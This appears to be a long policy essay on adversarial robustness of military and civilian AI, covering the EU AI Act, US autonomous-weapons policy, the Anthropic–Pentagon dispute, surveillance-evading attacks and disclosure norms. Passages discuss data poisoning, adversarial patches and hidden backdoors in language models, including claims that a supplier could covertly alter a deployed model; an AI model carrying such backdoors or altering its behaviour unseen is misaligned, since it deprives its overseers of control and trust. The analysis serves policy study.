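The EU's AI Act makes robustness a condition for selling some civilian systems. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree throughout their working lives. For natural robustness, systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from their surroundings. Under a separate requirement for adversarial robustness, they must resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour.

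For the second requirement, Article 15 lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Makers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to these attacks. Fines for breaking the rules for high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

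Article 15 sets no minimum score for robustness. Whether the company's detector is robust enough depends on its purpose, the risks and the state of the art, and technical standards are meant to supply the detail. A useful standard would require testing with an adaptive attack and state what the attacker may change. If it required only a fixed digital test, a maker could comply by using a defence that merely hides the gradient.

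Most of the classic examples in robustness research fall outside the direct duty in Article 15 of the AI Act. Cars and many civil drones come under separate EU safety laws, and the Act only requires lawmakers to take its standards into account when they write detailed rules under those laws. A driverless car that misread a stop sign would therefore not breach Article 15 itself. The company's product could be covered if a city used it as a safety component in managing road traffic, such as to close a tunnel when a vehicle stopped inside. A camera that only counted cars for a planning study probably would not be covered.

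The original law required makers to meet Article 15 from 2 August 2026 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in traffic safety, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the standards were late. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

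Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who makes or uses them. If a company sells the same detector to cities and armies, the version on the civilian market must therefore comply, but a modified copy sold only to an army is exempt. A military system that later moves to civilian use, such as a surplus drone detector bought by a police force, becomes subject to the Act.

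An army can therefore buy a detector that would not be robust enough for civilian use in a tunnel, although the detector may still have been tested. The exclusion leaves testing to defence ministries, on the grounds that member states are responsible for national security and that the law of war is a better framework for military AI. The civilian requirement may still help armies indirectly, because a company that has built a robust detector for cities has little reason to remove the protection from the military version.

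### Testing weapons against opponents who adapt

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous. Most of the Ukrainian drones that lock onto a target after a pilot clicks on it would count as semi-autonomous.

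Both kinds must work as expected in tests under realistic conditions, against "adaptive adversaries" who take practicable countermeasures. They must also complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or ask the operator. If the developers change the system, for example by retraining its model, testers must check it again.

This is close to the standard that RAND proposed. Painted lorries, smoke, decoys and printed patches would normally matter much more than invisible noise added to a digital image. A good test of the company's method would let a red team study the drone, alter the patches after each flight and try again.

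The directive has no pass mark. One tester might consider it practicable to test against a patch designed with full knowledge of the detector, since an enemy could capture a drone and study it, while another might test only plain camouflage. Retesting also makes fast updates difficult. If a full test takes six weeks and the developers retrain the model every month, the army must either use an old model or shorten the test.

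Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use. Exceptions include some systems that defend bases and ships under human supervision. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that no weapon had needed this review by March 2019. In 2023 an official said the process had begun but the details were classified. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether reviewers have ever rejected a weapon because its vision was easy to fool.

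The directive is an internal policy, not an act of Congress, so the Pentagon can change it or waive parts of it. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision lengthened it from 15 to 24 pages and added a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits on development.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another revision within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The stated aims, quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, include eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial and open-source AI for military use. The policy is meant to bring in software like the company's published code.

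Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, a week later to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks if it shortened testing. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the senator counted robustness to adversarial manipulation among the directive's main safeguards and warned that weakening them could cause friendly fire and civilian harm. Testing could be faster without being weaker if testers automated simulations but kept the field trials against a red team, which are the hardest part to replace.

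In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide. Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported in December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the command's planners now have near-term deadlines. More autonomous weapons may therefore reach the testers soon.

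### A smaller test office

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks the military's tests, from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not want the armed services to be the only judges of their own weapons. The services still run most of the trials, but the office approves the test plans for major programmes, assesses the results and reports to Congress. Each employee now has about twice as many programmes to follow unless the office oversees fewer of them, in which case some will lose an independent check.

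The cut probably matters more for adversarial testing than for routine measurements. Any competent crew can record how often a drone finds a lorry in clear weather, but it takes a specialist to notice that a red team used outdated adversarial patches, or that a defence hid the model's gradients without making it more robust. A service that wants its new drone quickly has little reason to look for such flaws. No public evidence yet connects the cut with a particular AI weapon that failed or passed when it should not have.

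NATO has less power over its members' weapons than the Pentagon has over its own. The reliability principle in its 2021 AI strategy is that allies should define the purpose of each AI application and test its safety, security and robustness for that purpose throughout its life. The strategy also commits allies to try to protect AI from manipulation and sabotage. These commitments are political, and NATO cannot block a national weapon that falls short of them. They apply more directly to systems that NATO runs itself, such as its version of Maven.

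Most NATO members must also check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances, under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Turkey are not parties to the protocol, though the Pentagon conducts legal reviews under its own policy. Article 36 does not mention adversarial examples, but a drone that mistakes a school bus for a military one after a simple change of paint may be unlawful to use near civilians. The lawyers reviewing the drone will know about this flaw only if someone has tested it on repainted vehicles.

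## The dispute over research that makes weapons more reliable

A drone trained to recognise repainted school buses should make fewer mistakes, but an army that trusts the drone may use it more often. Campaigners, researchers, companies and governments disagree about which effect matters more, whom a defence protects when a repressive state owns the system, and how much researchers should publish. In 2026 a dispute over reliability reached the US courts after the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons.

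### Fewer mistakes per strike, or more strikes

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers, who get frightened and angry. On this view, mistaking civilians or friendly troops for the enemy is a technical fault that robustness research helps fix. President Trump also made "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" systems one of four priorities in his June 2026 memorandum on military AI, though Kane and Chaudhry point out that he gave no office the job and directed no money to it.

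Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in *Losing Humanity* (2012), partly because replacing soldiers with machines could make it easier to go to war and shift the burden of conflict onto civilians. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended ruling out autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects. For people who hold these views, a weapon's fragility is a good reason not to deploy it, and a researcher who removes that fragility makes the weapon more likely to be used.

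Suppose an army makes 1,000 autonomous strikes a month and 4% hit the wrong people. Better training cuts the error rate to 1%, and the army, now more confident, makes 6,000 strikes a month. The number of strikes that hit the wrong people rises from 40 to 60 a month.

| What the 5,000 extra strikes replace | Wrong strikes before | Wrong strikes after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the army would not have attacked | 40 | 60 |
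| Strikes with other weapons, 3% of which go wrong | 190 | 60 |

If the extra strikes don't replace other attacks, civilians are safer only while the number of strikes grows by a smaller factor than the error rate shrinks, which in this example means fewer than 4,000 strikes a month. If they replace attacks that would have used less accurate weapons, civilians are much safer. Armies don't publish the figures needed to tell which case is closer to the truth.

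Robustness training usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered scenes, so it may not lower a weapon's overall error rate if opponents alter only a few. It also does not protect civilians whom the weapon's owner intends to hit.

Armies may use weapons before they are reliable, which weakens the case for leaving them fragile. Ukraine adopted AI guidance while its software still couldn't reliably tell soldiers from civilians, although a person normally chose the target. Fragility does discourage some use, since Kane and Chaudhry expect operators to bypass systems they don't trust. But operators often learn to distrust a system by watching it fail, and those failures may kill people.

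Better test results would settle only part of the dispute. The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate they are. Error rates could in principle persuade Arkin, but not someone who thinks a machine should never choose to kill a person.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon said about reliability

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's language model Claude in 2024 and later used it in the Maven targeting system. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

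Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that frontier AI systems, the most advanced general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

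Amodei therefore argued against deploying these weapons yet because they were fragile, and offered to help fix that. A campaigner for a ban would object to the offer. Amodei also wanted proper oversight, because without it he did not trust the weapons to exercise the judgement of trained troops, so higher accuracy alone might not have satisfied him.

The statement contains no error rates or test results, so the claim is hard for outsiders to check. The experiments with patches and painted vehicles tested specialised vision models, so they are weak evidence about Claude.

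Pentagon officials do not seem to have argued that Claude was reliable enough. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the negotiations. At a meeting on 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that other suppliers had never raised them, and that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept.

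A week later the Pentagon raised a different reliability concern, that Anthropic itself might be the attacker. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memo that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also mentioned hidden backdoors and said Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

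Judge Lin found that once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed Claude, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what users type. The government backed away from its claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as its remaining argument.

In a second case, judges at the federal appeals court in Washington considered future versions of Claude instead. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the Pentagon can't use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon will need new models, and Anthropic shapes each one in training.

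The two courts considered different threat models. Tampering with an installed model requires access that Anthropic lacks, but a supplier that wanted to corrupt the next model could do so before delivery, much as a data poisoner would. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use, and Lin noted that the government had not explained why this was insufficient. One possible reason is that testing may miss backdoors, which the TrojAI programme has had difficulty finding in large language models. But that problem would apply equally to every supplier, so it does not justify excluding only Anthropic.

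### Who decides how an army uses a model

On 27 February Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief, and ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Amodei had written the day before that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Both sides agreed that the government makes military decisions, but they disagreed about whether a limit in a supply contract is one.

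*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, supports the Pentagon's view. It argues that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk even if it means no harm. Michael gave an example in a court declaration, saying Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit.

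Anthropic's limits were only contractual, however. Lin found that the company could not enforce them technically, and found no evidence that it had sought any other role in military decisions. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The army could still have built the same weapon with another company's model, so the refusal restricted the use of Claude more than the development of autonomous weapons.

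Michael does expect companies to make some judgements about how people use their models. In Stassis (2026), *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, he says they must be "careful and thoughtful" about models that others could turn into weapons. He was speaking of cyberattack tools such as Anthropic's Mythos, so this doesn't contradict his position on Claude. But it means he objects to a company restricting the US military, not to restrictions on use in general.

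### Two rulings on the same refusal

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" under two different laws, and the company challenged each in a different court.

On 27 August Lin set aside the exclusion under the older law, which concerns adversaries who sabotage or subvert military systems. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk. Michael wrote of the contract, "I think we are very close here".

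On 25 September the appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion under a 2018 law. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive, because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat.

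On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop that seventeen former officials supported the request. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the exclusion under the 2018 law still stands.

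A court victory might come too late to restore Anthropic's military business. In September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Neither court had to decide whether Claude or any other model is reliable enough to select and attack targets by itself.

### Attacks that protect the people being watched

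Mass surveillance, the subject of Anthropic's other limit, is the basis for an objection to robustness research that doesn't depend on error rates. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue that the people who attack a system may be in the right. A face recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, and a defence against one works against the other. They criticise DARPA for announcing, when it launched GARD, that machine learning must be incapable of being deceived, without specifying who might be trying to deceive it.

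They give three examples of useful attacks. Photographers can alter pictures of a protest so that software doesn't detect the faces. People can test whether a company trained a model on their photograph, which may help them sue. And researchers can reconstruct a secret credit-scoring model to find out whether it discriminates by race or sex. Defences against these attacks would also protect these systems' owners from scrutiny.

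Albert and colleagues also describe an imagined arms race. Protesters wear masks, so the state improves its software to recognise partly covered faces. The protesters switch to patterned clothing, and the state hardens its software with a free toolkit from Baidu. They then wear adversarial glasses, and the state gives up on faces and starts identifying people by their irises or the way they walk. The protesters end up under more invasive surveillance than at the start.

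However, the state takes that last step because its defences have failed. A more robust face recognition system would have given the state less reason to scan irises, though it would also have identified the protesters sooner. The example suggests that a contest between a state and its critics can escalate, but it is weaker evidence that stronger defences cause the escalation.

*Adversarial for Good?* (2021), by some of the same researchers, examined the social impact statements attached to papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It found that most researchers working on adversarial attacks assumed in their statements that robustness is always desirable and that attackers are in the wrong.

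In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues studied Fawkes and LowKey, tools that slightly alter people's photographs before they post them online, so that companies can't use the pictures to recognise them. They pointed out that a company can keep the pictures until better software can overcome the alterations. Users can't change copies the company has already collected, so it could then recognise all of them, even years later.

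Attacks may not protect people for long, because ordinary progress in computer vision can defeat them. This also makes robustness research look less to blame when the protection fails. Protesters can switch to clothing with a new pattern, but the police can still run better software on old video.

Albert and colleagues want suppliers to refuse to harden systems for customers who would use them against protesters, and to consider tools that switch themselves off when misused. They admit that similar voluntary measures have struggled to restrain the spyware industry. Another obstacle may be that few armies or police forces would knowingly buy a product that could switch itself off. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a supplier partly because it feared the company might switch off its model.

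### Publishing an attack

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the maker privately and gives it a fixed time, often 90 days, to prepare a fix before publishing. This works well when one maker can send the same small fix to every user. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, recommend that AI developers and security specialists experiment with extending such practices to AI models. The FlyTrap researchers similarly told DJI and HoverAir about the umbrella before describing it publicly.

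A vision model in a weapon is much slower to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines, but a model's weakness to an adversarial pattern is spread across its weights, and nobody can identify the faulty ones. The owner has to collect or generate pictures of the pattern, retrain the model and check that it hasn't become worse at recognising everything else. Testers then have to approve it again, and crews may have to install it on each aircraft by hand. A new pattern may still fool the retrained model.

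Suppose repairs take a time $R$, and an opponent who hears nothing would need an average time $\mu$ to discover the weakness, with the same chance of success each day. If a researcher publishes at once and the opponent copies the attack immediately, the weapon is exposed for the whole of $R$. If the researcher tells only the owner, the average exposure is

$$R-\mu\left(1-e^{-R/\mu}\right)$$

| Time to repair | Opponent's average time to discover the weakness | Exposure after publication | Average exposure after a private report |
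|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 24 months | 1 week | About 1 hour |
| 6 months | 24 months | 6 months | 3 weeks |
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 3.4 months |

Private reporting saves more than five months in the second row, but only about two and a half in the third, where the opponent may have captured a drone to study. If the researcher tells nobody, the owner has no reason to start a repair, so the weapon stays exposed from the day the opponent finds the weakness until the owner notices.

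The calculation leaves out much of the value of publishing. Makers have sometimes ignored private reports, which is why software researchers set deadlines after which they publish. An attack that transfers may also work on a dozen other models, including civilian ones, whose owners the researcher can't identify. Other researchers can learn from a published attack and use it to expose defences that only seem to work.

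Deciding whom to tell is also awkward. A researcher who finds a pattern that hides vehicles from many detectors would be taking a side by warning one army and not its enemy. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and success rates but leave out any printable pattern and the names of fielded systems. This would slow down a small armed group more than a state whose machine learning experts could optimise a new pattern from the description.

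### Taking defence money

Surveys suggest that researchers' attitudes to military funding depend heavily on what it is for. Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but were less opposed to other military uses, especially logistics. They had little trust in national militaries, and a strong majority wanted institutions to review papers for possible harm before publication. In a smaller CSET survey of US AI professionals in 2020, most were positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded projects.

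Robustness research is hard to classify because the same training method could keep a supply lorry on the road or a missile on its target. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which analysed drone video. Google let the contract expire. In 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Former heads of the US armed services and a group of Catholic theologians also filed in support of Anthropic.

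Refusing military money does not keep results away from the military. Civilian agencies paid for the FlyTrap research, and armies can still read it. But the source of the money can influence which questions researchers ask. GARD, for example, paid teams to stop deception and did not require them to consider who might have a good reason to deceive a machine.

The terms of a contract may therefore matter as much as the funder. A researcher who wanted to publish freely might accept a GARD grant and decline a SABER contract. Anthropic kept its own limits on use when it accepted a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and it lost the business when the Pentagon would no longer agree to those limits. A university laboratory that publishes its methods can't set such limits, because an army can read the paper and use the methods without a contract.
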